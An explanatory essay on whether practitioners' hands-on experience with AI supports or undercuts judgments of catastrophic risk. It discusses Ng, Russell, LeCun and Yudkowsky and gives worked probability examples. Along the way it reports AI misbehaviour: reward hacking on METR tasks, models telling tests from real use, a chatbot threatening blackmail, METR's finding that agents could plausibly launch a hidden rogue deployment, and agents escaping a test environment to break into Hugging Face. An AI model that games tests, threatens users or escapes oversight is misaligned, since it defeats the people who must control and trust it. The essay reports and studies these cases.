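# Hands-on familiarity with AI systems and judgments of catastrophic risk

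## What does it mean to know an AI system at first hand?

Hands-on familiarity with an AI system is the knowledge a person gains by working with it directly rather than by reading about it or reasoning from theory. Practitioners, the people whose regular work is to build, train, debug, test or deploy AI systems, have the most of it. Many of them cite it when they judge catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They reach opposite conclusions. An engineer who debugs failing systems every day may find talk of catastrophe absurd, while a tester who uses a new model for weeks may become afraid.

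Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave the engineer's view at a conference in 2015. He called talk of a superintelligent machine making its own decisions absurd, and said the engineers in the audience knew how hard it was to feed such systems any input at all. Matthew Rahtz quotes the remark in *Truth in the ‘Killer Robots’ Angle?* (2017) as a sign of defensiveness in the field. It was probably not Suleyman's whole view, since he and his co-founders called AI safety and ethics important that same year in their answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). Around that time, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng made a similar point by comparing such worries to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. By contrast, some of the people who tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023 were afraid.

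An AI practitioner's opinions about the field may not come from hands-on work. Rahtz was working in AI in Zürich when he described a persistent unease about the field, and he traced that unease to reading economists, philosophers and the mass media.

### Kinds of contact

"I work with these systems" can describe very different jobs, and each one gives a partial view.

Engineers who maintain a deployed product learn about reliability. In a 2015 passage quoted by Rahtz, Tesla wrote that getting a machine-learning system 99% correct is relatively easy, but getting it 99.9999% correct is vastly harder. Over a million decisions, that is the difference between 10,000 errors and one. Engineers who work to close that gap see how systems fail under conditions that no tester anticipated. But customers rarely report correct answers, so these engineers mostly don't hear about the successes. They also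 know the model through a single application, which may use an older or cheaper version and may never use most of the model's capabilities.

People who train models see how data and rewards shape behaviour, but they see much of this through instruments such as evaluation scores and training metrics, which miss some behaviour. For example, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that ordinary bugs lower a test score or cause a spike in a metric, which helps trace them to a specific change, but this habit crept in without any such signal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 experts, says that even developers often cannot explain a model's behaviour in a meaningful way or anticipate specific failures.

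Red teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it behave badly, shows what the system can do at its worst. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda for the field, credits the method with success at finding vulnerabilities but notes that red teams sometimes miss them. The agenda singles out settings where several AI systems interact, because failures there often emerge unexpectedly and are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. When a red teamer gets a terrible answer, they learn that it is possible, but much less about how often it would come up when nobody was trying to get it. Finding nothing is weak evidence of safety, and weaker still if the model behaves differently under test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models had become better at telling tests from real use.

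People who use a model heavily every day learn its habits and where it is weak, at least on the tasks they give it. The leading systems of 2025 could answer expert-level science questions but still stumble when counting the objects in a picture, a pattern that researchers call "jagged". But developers often train models on human approval, and people can approve of poor answers. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. A user's growing confidence in such a system would be weak evidence of its quality.

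The last kind of contact is privileged access, which means using a model, or a version of one, that the public cannot use. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had an unusual amount of it in early 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how its researchers worked with the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and saw non-public information such as how the companies used those models internally. They concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have launched a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents operates by itself without any human knowing, and that the agents plausibly had a motive to do so. No member of the public could have reached that conclusion by using a chatbot, however heavily. But developers decide who gets this access, and members of the public cannot repeat the work, so they have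 to take much of it on trust.

These kinds of contact can overlap. An employee of an AI company may both help to train a model and use an unreleased version of it. Still, when someone offers experience as evidence, it helps to know which kind they had.

### Capability failures and control failures

The kind of failure the person saw also matters. In a capability failure, a system cannot do what someone asked, such as when a chatbot miscounts the chairs in a photograph. In a control failure, a system competently does something its developers or users did not want.

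The goblins are a harmless, everyday control failure. The metaphors worked well enough, but nobody had asked for them. OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality. Training for that personality used a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) meant to favour playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers with goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problems. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their goblin mentions. The habit then spread to answers outside that personality, partly because OpenAI reused model-written text as training material. GPT‑5.5 had the habit too, because its training had started before anyone found the cause.

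The two kinds of failure can look alike from the outside. If a coding assistant returns a program that passes its tests but doesn't work, it may have been unable to write the program, or it may have exploited a flaw in the tests. Researchers at METR encountered the second case when several models got impossibly high scores on METR's tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) argues that the models did not misunderstand the assignment, since the same models disavowed the cheating strategies when asked. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model's answer about cheating is just another output, but it does make simple inability a poor explanation.

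Ordinary vocabulary tends to hide whether an AI system failed because it lacked ability or because it capably did something nobody wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines "reliability" as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends, so both kinds of failure count against it. "AI is still unreliable" could therefore mean that systems are too weak to be dangerous, which gives some comfort, at least about present systems. It could also mean that they do capable things nobody wanted, which gives no comfort. An engineer who logs every failure simply as an error will have trouble telling which reading the log supports.

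Brittleness is the tendency of a system to fail when a task changes slightly from those it handles well. Reward hacking is earning a high score in training or testing by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the intended task. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) explains that developers measure proxies for what they want. They want working code but measure passed tests, or want helpful conversation but measure user ratings, so a system can raise the measure without delivering what they want. His simplest example is a boat in a video game that speeds in circles collecting power-ups and never finishes the race. Rogero writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, but his basic account of proxies is widely accepted.

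Some cases count as both reward hacking and brittleness. Rogero describes models trained to detect pneumonia in chest scans that relied on signs of which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. They did much worse on unfamiliar scans. He classes this as reward hacking, since the models found a shortcut to a good score. A doctor at a new hospital would just see a brittle tool that fails on her patients.

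A changed task can also reveal that a system has the wrong aim, even though its skill survives. In another experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and navigated to the old location. The agent still navigated well, so this is a control failure under the definitions here, though a bystander might also call it brittle.

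### Tacit knowledge and the pull of the vivid

Practitioners often cannot say exactly why a system reassures or frightens them. This need not count against them, because they may be relying on tacit knowledge, which guides a person's judgments or actions but which the person cannot fully state. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) gives the example of medical students who struggle for weeks before they can make out true shapes in an X-ray of a lung, and who eventually learn a skill that no description could have taught them.

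The idea of tacit knowledge is easy to abuse, because anyone can claim that a hunch is knowledge they cannot put into words. Thornton (2020) points out in *Tacit knowledge* that it is hard to show how something can be both tacit and knowledge. His solution ties tacit knowledge to practical skill in a particular context. That fits an engineer's feel for how to get good work out of a model, but it is less clear that it fits a feeling about humanity's future.

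Other terms describe how experience can change a judgment without informing it. One is salience, which is how strongly something stands out in attention or memory, whatever its value as evidence. One user of an early chatbot reported that it had threatened to blackmail, hack and ruin them. Such a threat is hard to forget, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse.

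The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. An engineer who has fixed three AI failures in one morning can easily recall examples of incompetent AI, but none of a catastrophe.

The recency effect is the tendency to give the latest experiences more weight than they deserve as evidence. A tester whose last session with a model was the most startling may give that session too much weight when judging the whole month of testing.

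A selection effect is a pattern that arises from who or what gets into a sample rather than from the cause under study. The maintenance engineer's queue of bug reports is subject to this effect. The public record of testers' reactions is too, since someone who tried a new model and felt nothing in particular has little reason to write about it.

### When a reaction carries knowledge

A person's reaction to an AI system reflects knowledge about catastrophic risk if they would have reacted differently had the danger been different. If they react to whatever was vivid or recent, regardless of the danger, their reaction reflects salience.

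The test is easiest to see where someone can check the answer. Thornton describes poultry workers who learn to tell the sex of day-old chicks from subtle visual cues. After four to six weeks of instruction and practice, a new worker might sort 200 chicks in 25 minutes with 95% accuracy. The worker's verdict on a chick counts as knowledge, however poorly the worker can explain it, because it would very probably have been different if the chick had been of the other sex. Thornton also describes Polynesian navigators who crossed hundreds of miles of open sea by a skill they couldn't put into words on dry land. Their skill worked only in the seas and winds of their own part of the world, so their judgments could pass the test there and fail it elsewhere.

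The person also doesn't have to be able to defend the reaction. Polanyi cites an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify the syllables when asked. A tester who says "I can't tell you why, but this worries me" could likewise be reacting to a real danger without being able to identify it. But the psychologists knew which syllables came with a shock, whereas nobody knows which signs in an AI system precede a catastrophe. Practitioners' feelings about catastrophe have therefore never been corrected against known outcomes, and such correction is one of the usual conditions for trusting an expert's intuition.

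The test also comes in degrees, and a little probability theory makes this precise. On hearing of someone's reaction, a listener should update as follows:

odds of danger afterwards = odds of danger before × (chance of the reaction if the danger is real ÷ chance of the reaction if it is not)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener puts the chance that a new model is dangerous at 10%, and then learns that an experienced tester is frightened of it. If 80% of such testers would be frightened by a dangerous model and 60% by a harmless one, the listener should raise the estimate to about 13%. If only 10% would be frightened by a harmless model, the listener should raise it to about 47%, even though the tester may be equally frightened in both cases. The same reasoning applies to the engineer's dismissal. If today's products would fail every day whether or not their successors were dangerous,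 the dismissal should hardly change anyone's estimate.

A person's reaction to an AI system can come partly from knowledge and partly from how memorable an example is. In November 2025, a safety researcher at OpenAI who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include the words in a check of the model's verbal habits. "Goblin" is an odd, memorable word, which probably had a lot to do with the request. But its use in ChatGPT had in fact risen by 175% since the launch of GPT‑5.1, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. Later investigation found that "raccoon," "troll," "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

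## Why do some engineers who see AI fail every day dismiss catastrophe?

Andrew Ng compared dangerous AI to overpopulation on Mars, which is probably the best-known dismissal by an engineer. Few people at the time had more hands-on familiarity with AI. He had taught the subject at Stanford and helped start Google Brain, a Google AI research group. By 2015 he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, which used deep learning (training large neural networks on data) to improve its search results and advertisements.

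### The Mars remark and its versions

The fullest version dates from late February 2015, when the news site Fusion, later renamed Splinter, asked Ng about the warnings of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng speaks for "those of us shipping AI technology" and sees no path by which the software they write could turn evil. He thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away and didn't know how to work productively on something so distant. He compared it to the possibility that in hundreds of years people might have overcrowded Mars and be dying of its pollution, which he also didn't think was productive to work on now.

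Ng also offered some evidence from machine translation. Translation programs had by then processed nearly all the text that exists in both English and Chinese, but they still translated much worse than people, who can read only a small fraction of it in a lifetime. Ng concluded that people learn very differently, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. The interviewer, who had asked whether sentient AI might exist in 40 years, pointed out that Ng hadn't answered.

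In March 2015, at a conference run by the chipmaker Nvidia, Ng gave a shorter version and distinguished intelligence from sentience. *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023), a blog post, quotes him as conceding that killer robots might exist in the far future. He said he didn't work on preventing them for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars.

A year later he told the Structure Data conference in San Francisco that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he had no objection to committees on the subject but didn't want to sit on one. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes a version with a new ending: "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out."

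Ng's remark became shorter and broader over time. In 2015 he was mostly explaining why he didn't work on the problem himself. By 2016 he was judging anyone who worried about it, and in 2017 he also predicted that people would have ample warning.

Throughout these years Ng named jobs as the real danger. Stanford News' *Stanford’s Robot Makers* quotes him calling AI "automation on steroids", which would put the people whose work it automates most at risk. In 2015 he expected machines to displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. In 2016 he said deep learning would replace jobs within a couple of years, and suggested a basic income or paying people to study. Lynch (2017) reports that he put the point more harshly in a talk at Stanford's business school, saying that hype about evil AI was being used to whitewash job displacement.

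### What could an engineer know?

Ng was claiming that dangerous AI is very far off, that nobody can do anything useful about it yet, and that worrying about it draws attention from nearer harms. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

Hands-on work gives good support to a modest version of the claim about distance. Ng could see that the methods of 2015 were nowhere near human ability, and the translation example is a fair illustration. But "hundreds of years" is a forecast about ideas nobody had yet had, and engineers who ship products built on existing ideas learn little about when new ones will arrive. In March 2018, Microsoft researchers claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Other researchers disputed this, but the gap Ng described had clearly narrowed in three years. One example can't settle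 how much we can infer about later systems from present failures.

Engineers' expertise bears more directly on the claim that nothing useful can be done, since engineers learn which problems they can make progress on. A commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a 2015 discussion on the forum LessWrong (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), distinguished Ng's complaint that there was no fruitful open problem to work on from his complaint that the danger was far off. But when Ng said he didn't know how to work on the danger, he was describing his own knowledge, and someone else might find a way.

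Dario Amodei had worked with Ng at Baidu and later co-founded Anthropic. In 2016 he and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described problems that researchers could study on the systems of the day, such as reward hacking and the behaviour of a system whose inputs differ from its training data. It was not obvious that solving these would make a far more capable system safe. But the paper is strong evidence that there was something to work on, and Amodei had seen much the same technology as Ng.

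The claim about distraction is mostly about newspapers, voters and research budgets, and building speech recognition gives no special insight into those. Ng's work did show him which tasks software was beginning to take over, but other people drew a different lesson from the same engineering. Rahtz had planned to argue in his 2017 essay that unemployment was by far the most pressing issue, but he changed his mind as he read about self-driving vehicles. A talented hacker could build a working demonstration in about a month, but Google's driverless buggy could safely go only 25 mph and didn't work in snow. He concluded that machines would replace workers gradually and with advance warning. By the same reasoning, an engineer who finds AI too unreliable to threaten humanity should expect it to take jobs slowly.

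The word "evil" and Ng's stress on sentience are also problematic. Several people in the LessWrong discussion objected that the worry had never been about machines turning evil. One said the danger is that a system's programming departs from what its programmers value. This is a control failure, and it doesn't require the system to feel anything. Ng may have been right that no path led from Baidu's software to malice, but most of the concern doesn't depend on malice.

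### Russell's reply

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, answered that a better comparison is a plan to move the human race to Mars without asking what people will breathe, drink or eat when they arrive. Nobody was trying to overpopulate Mars, but AI researchers were already putting great effort into building more capable machines and giving little thought to what would happen if they succeeded.

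Russell could accept Ng's dates and still reject his conclusion, because a voyage that takes a century to prepare still needs an air supply. Rahtz makes a similar point about JASON, a group that advises the US Department of Defense. In a 2017 report, JASON called the claimed existential threats "at best uninformed" and saw no sign of a revolution in general-purpose AI. Rahtz replies that the people who were concerned thought the danger serious enough to prepare for even if it was a long way off.

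The two comparisons differ mainly in how much warning they imply. A colony becomes overcrowded slowly, after long success, and the settlers can see it coming. Settlers without air die when they arrive. Ng's patience is reasonable if dangerous AI would resemble the crowded colony, even if AI advances quickly. If it would resemble the missing air, a distant date is much less comforting, because people could miss the last good chance to prepare without noticing. Neither the analogies nor experience with the speech recognition of 2015 shows which case dangerous AI would resemble.

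Russell's reply is strongest against the claim that nothing useful can be done, since a crew can work on life support long before launch. Even here, the analogy slightly favors his side, because mission planners know what lungs need and what Martian air contains, whereas nobody in 2015 knew how a human-level AI would work. Ng could fairly have answered that nobody can design life support for an unknown ship. The research that followed is better evidence of whether useful work was possible than either Mars analogy.

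Russell's picture has little bearing on whether safety work distracts from other problems. It does suggest that safety is a job for the people who build AI systems, and if so, it need not compete with help for displaced workers.

### Robots, cats and plumbers

Other practitioners argue from longer experience with machines in the physical world. Rodney Brooks directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum. His essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017) opens with a forecast that robots would cut the number of grounds and maintenance workers in the US from 1 million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years. Brooks objects that no robots were doing those jobs at the time.

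Some of his objections come from building and selling robots. He had seen how long factories keep old equipment, so he expected new machines to spread slowly. He also warns against inferring general competence from a single performance. If a person says that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, we can assume that the person knows roughly what shape a frisbee is and whether someone can eat one. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the same caption without knowing any of this. Current chatbots can easily answer the frisbee questions, so the example is out of date, but the caution still applies to recent systems because their abilities are so uneven.

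Brooks's other objections don't depend on robotics. He says that people who imagine a technology far beyond the present one can give it any powers they like, and nobody can refute them. He also expects people to encounter many mildly troublesome machines before a very dangerous one, and to adapt along the way. This is again the forecast of ample warning, which he offers as a judgment about how technology develops.

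Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta for years, has relied heavily on the claim that human-level AI is still far off. According to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, he agreed in 2015 that human-level AI would raise important issues as it came near, but thought people should only discuss them for now. In 2024 he said that before anyone urgently worked out how to control systems much smarter than people, somebody should have a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. A cat has a working model of its physical surroundings, a lasting memory and some ability to plan, and LeCun thought the leading AI systems lacked all of these. In 2025 he left Meta to found a company based on this diagnosis, which builds AI meant to learn how the physical world works.

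His view has not softened since. *Umjetna inteligencija neće nas sve ubiti*, a Bosnian-language Forbes article from September 2026, quotes him as saying there is no chance that AI will kill everyone within three years. He said that people who see AI mainly through software, data and algorithms sometimes forget how physical and unpredictable the real world is. He also compared the panic over individual incidents to condemning all plumbers for one plumber's mistake.

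Comparing AI systems with a cat is a good test of their physical understanding, but it misses other abilities that can do harm. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though none of them could have done a physical task like catching a mouse.

Killing everyone would be much harder than breaking into a company, so the sceptics' point about the physical world is stronger here. Eric Xing is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he compares making a lethal virus to building a Lego model without instructions, and says the temperature, the environment and the order of the steps all have to be right. If it were easy, he says, drug design would be easy too.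 His objection draws on experience of biology as much as of AI.

Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, gives the usual answer that the system could get people to do the physical work. Scientists already ask AI models which experiments to run, and he finds it easy to imagine a much smarter model tricking someone into building and releasing a virus. So the dispute is partly about whether an AI system would need laboratory skills of its own or could rely on people who have them. A roboticist's experience is useful for judging the first possibility but much less useful for the second, which depends on how well people resist manipulation and how well laboratories catch mistakes.

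### Ng's argument in 2026

Ng is as dismissive as he was in 2015, but on different grounds. He told Bloomberg TV that warnings of human extinction from AI were "much more science fiction than science", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. According to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*, he accepted that AI brings real risks, including to cybersecurity, and wanted the industry to work on better testing and safeguards.

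He developed the point in New Delhi in October 2026, while discussing the Hugging Face attack. In NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026), he calls what happened "engineering problems to be solved" and compares AI to aviation. Engineers have repeatedly found and fixed problems with aeroplanes, and can now control them pretty well, though not perfectly. He thinks AI is in the middle of the same process.

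This argument now depends on engineers finding and fixing failures before any becomes irreparable, and no longer on dangerous AI being centuries away. Ng's experience is more relevant to this claim than to a forecast about the distant future, because engineers spend their time finding and fixing failures. But aviation became safe partly because investigators could study each crash and change the next aircraft. People who fear a permanent loss of control are worried about a failure that nobody can repair afterward. A long record of repairable failures is some evidence that the next one will be repairable too, but weaker evidence if the next system can do things the earlier ones couldn't.

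Ng told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century. Hands-on experience could not establish a figure that low. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, a statistical rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on its chance per trial at about 3/n. Lowering that limit to one in 10 million per century would take 30 million observed centuries of advanced AI without an extinction.

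The number therefore has to come from an argument about how extinction would happen. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction would take seven steps in a row, each with a one in ten chance of succeeding if the earlier ones had. The chance of all seven succeeding would be 0.1⁷, or one in 10 million. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethicist and former US official, reasons somewhat like this in the Forbes article, where she questions how realistic the necessary chain of events is. But a system that plans well and can try again would improve its chances at every step. If each step had a one in two chance, the chance of all seven succeeding would be one in 128. Most of the disagreement is about the chances at each step, and an engineer who has watched weak systems fail has not observed them.

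Ng also says that companies talk up AI's dangers to win publicity, to convince investors that their technology is powerful, and to persuade governments to restrict free models that compete with theirs. In 2026 he saw the latest wave of warnings as more such publicity, though Constantin writes that her outlet's reporting found imitation rather than coordination. A commercial motive is a reason to give a company's warning less weight, but it doesn't affect how dangerous the technology is. People who work in a field also have reasons to play down its dangers, and Ng founded the AI-education company DeepLearning.AI.

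### Sceptics inside the laboratories

The wave of warnings began in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the AI companies he had worked for of gambling with people's lives. The BBC interviewed several people who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind and doubted that AI would cause mass death. Some of them reacted to the warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to Mesazhi, an Albanian site that reported on the interviews.

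A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon found the new fear exaggerated because it came without details or evidence. Coxon had mentioned AI agents making and using biological weapons, for example, but had not explained how. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

Fraser's objection works best against people who think catastrophe is the likely outcome, such as Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It has less force against Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, because someone can hold that view and still agree that nothing about the outcome is inevitable.

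Some of the people who laughed may have thought the warnings were false, but others may have laughed because they had heard them before. Rishub Jain, who worked at DeepMind for seven years before founding an AI safety research company, told the BBC that people in the industry were joking partly because the idea was so old. He said employees of AI companies had not suddenly come to think the previous week that AI would kill everyone. Jain himself worries about specific problems, such as users and hackers getting around a model's safeguards.

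These interviews show that sceptics exist inside the leading companies, but not how common they are. The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday* describes other employees at some of the same companies who were urging their executives to pause. Both groups had close access to advanced AI, so access alone can't explain either group's beliefs.

### Objections that need no hands-on experience

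Anyone who read Coxon's posts could have made the former OpenAI employee's complaint about missing details. Several other objections that experienced people raise also don't depend on their experience, and listeners should treat these differently from objections that do, such as Ng's point that translation programs learn inefficiently. Outsiders have to take Ng's word for that, and the point loses force if the programs improve. But they can check for themselves whether an argument is vague, and better programs wouldn't make it less so.

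Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they come to resemble religious arguments. The article compares the extinction warnings with Elon Musk's plan to put people on Mars within five to seven years. A sceptic can ask whether Musk has a working vehicle, a lander or a base, and he has none of them, but the extinction warnings don't include a similar list of things to check.

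People who warn of catastrophe often reply that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without being able to predict the moves. That is true, but the analogy applies only if AI would be the much stronger player and would be playing against us, which is most of what the sceptics doubt. Researchers can already test some parts of the case, such as whether agents exceed their instructions or whether models give useful help with pathogens. The overall probability is much harder to test, which counts against Ng's one in 10 million as much as against Hubinger's 10%.

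Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade is a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. In Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, he says that the arguments for doom are unsound, appeal to a childish style of thinking, and help AI companies recruit certain people. His job gives him a good view of what attackers can do with software, but these remarks are about the arguments and the people they attract. He doesn't identify a particular faulty step, so a listener can learn little from the remarks except that a well-placed expert is unconvinced.

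Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who used to work with Google and co-founded the company Adaption, points to past warnings about AI. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, she recalls that OpenAI's Sam Altman thought GPT-2, a 2019 language model, was too dangerous to release, and says this now seems like a quaint memory. The episode is a reason to discount a developer's alarm about its own new model, but it has less bearing on extinction, because OpenAI's main worry was that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce misleading text.

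## How much do today's failures say about tomorrow's systems?

Engineers who reason from daily failures to a distant danger rarely write the argument out. It needs at least four premises:

1. Today's AI systems often fail, even at easy tasks.
2. They fail because they lack some ability, such as common sense.
3. A system would need that ability to be dangerous.
4. An ability that is missing today will stay missing for a long time.

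Engineers can report failures reliably, although bug reports leave out the successes. It is harder to show that a missing ability caused a given failure. In July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, called the figure scandalous. But according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model did about three times as well when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, but François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, accepted that general-purpose settings of this kind are fair, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. So at least some of the apparent inability came from the test set-up.

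A system that lacks an ability could still be dangerous if the harm doesn't require that ability. Even a system that usually fails could cause a harm that takes only one success.

The weakest premise is that a missing ability will stay missing. Like Ng's "hundreds of years", it is a forecast about future research, and experience with one system provides little evidence for such forecasts. An engineer who has worked with several generations of models has better evidence, because they have seen which failures went away and how fast.

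### Judging distance by difficulty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, challenged this premise in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Yudkowsky noticed that heads of AI laboratories tended to give three reasons for thinking AGI was decades away. They did not know how to build it with current tools, they found even current results very hard to get, and they worked with AI systems every day and saw how stupid these still were. He suspected that their forecasts estimated how long it would take to build AGI with the tools they already had.

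But the tools improve. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how many years it had taken before one graduate student could do in a week anything that the whole research community had once been able to do with neural networks. The most common answer was five. The poll was informal, and he didn't know the respondents' credentials, but the answer matched his own impression.

His more interesting point is that companies don't pay a lot of money for work a student can finish in a week, so engineers on leading projects spend their time on whatever is barely possible that year. Their work will feel equally difficult whether AGI is five or fifty years away, so that feeling isn't evidence for either timeline.

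Yudkowsky also gives historical examples. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky grants that these examples are selected and that plenty of people who said "fifty years" about something turned out to be right. He claims only that the forecasters who were wrong felt much the same at the time as those who were right.

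He once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, who had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, which are sentences where a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then getting 50–60% of these right, and the panellist was confident they would not reach 80–90%. Within months a paper reported up to 70%. Language models reached about 90% in 2019, so the forecast was at best narrowly right.

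The argument is strong against a general sense that AI is hard, but weaker against a specific claim about what is missing, such as LeCun's claim that leading systems lack a lasting memory and a model of the physical world. He could be wrong, but his claim doesn't rest on how hard anyone's job feels. Even if difficulty doesn't show that AGI is far away, that doesn't mean AGI is near. Yudkowsky thought the best forecasters would have said that it could be tomorrow or decades away.

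### When difficulty is a fair guide

The best objection is that hard problems have often stayed hard. A commenter in MetaFilter's 2017 discussion of the essay complained that AI had been ten years away for longer than they had been alive. Someone who answered every promise about AI in the past half-century with "it's harder than you think" would have been right most of the time.

A reader of the essay on LessWrong gave an example that helps show how much this record is worth. If you roll a 20-sided die until you get a 1, you should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before you roll the 1. That expectation is correct each time, but you get no warning that the 1 is coming.

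That is true if you know how many sides the die has, but nobody knows the equivalent number for AI. Suppose the die has either 20 or 100 sides, and you start out thinking both are equally likely. If you roll it 60 times without getting a 1, you should be about 92% confident that it has 100 sides, since a 20-sided die would go that long without a 1 less than 5% of the time. A long run of failure is therefore evidence that success is rare.

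However, this works only if every attempt has the same chance of success. AI researchers have far more money and computing power than they had in 1990, so they make attempts more often, and a new method can change the chance that an attempt succeeds.

Chollet published the first ARC test in 2019 as a set of visual puzzles that people find easy and machines find hard. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best score rose from 20% in 2020 to only about 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in between. Someone who concluded in 2020, from the test's difficulty, that machines were far from solving it would have seemed right for more than three years.

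Then researchers began to let systems search for a solution, or adapt themselves to the puzzle, during the test. The top score in the 2024 competition was 55.5%, and at the end of that year a preview of OpenAI's o3 reached 88%, at an estimated cost of $20,000 per puzzle. Extrapolating from the years of slow progress worked well until the method changed, but it could not predict when that would happen.

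### A worked example

The formula for updating on a tester's fear also works for test results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dangerous systems are either 30 or 5 years away, and an engineer considers both equally likely. The engineer then watches a current system attempt a difficult task. The system has a 0.95 probability of failing if dangerous systems are 30 years away and 0.85 if they are 5 years away, so its probability of succeeding is 0.05 in the first case and 0.15 in the second.

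If the system fails:

chance that danger is far = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53%

If it succeeds:

chance that danger is near = 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.05) = 75%

The failure barely changes the engineer's mind because it was likely whether danger was near or far, but the success changes it a lot because it was three times as likely if danger was near. This doesn't favour the alarmed side, because the engineer will see a failure 90% of the time and a success only 10% of the time. The frequent small shifts towards "far" exactly balance the rare large shifts towards "near".

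With these numbers, ten independent failures in a row would make an engineer about 75% confident that danger is far, as large a shift as one success produces in the other direction. An engineer may have seen thousands of failures, but they are seldom independent. If a model miscounts the chairs in a thousand photographs because of one flaw in how it processes images, the engineer has learned about only one flaw.

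The result also depends on the choice of task. If the system would fail a task only half the time if danger were near, a single failure would raise the probability that danger is far to about 66%. Failures are more informative when we would hardly expect them from the predecessor of a dangerous system, which is probably not true of failing to count chairs.

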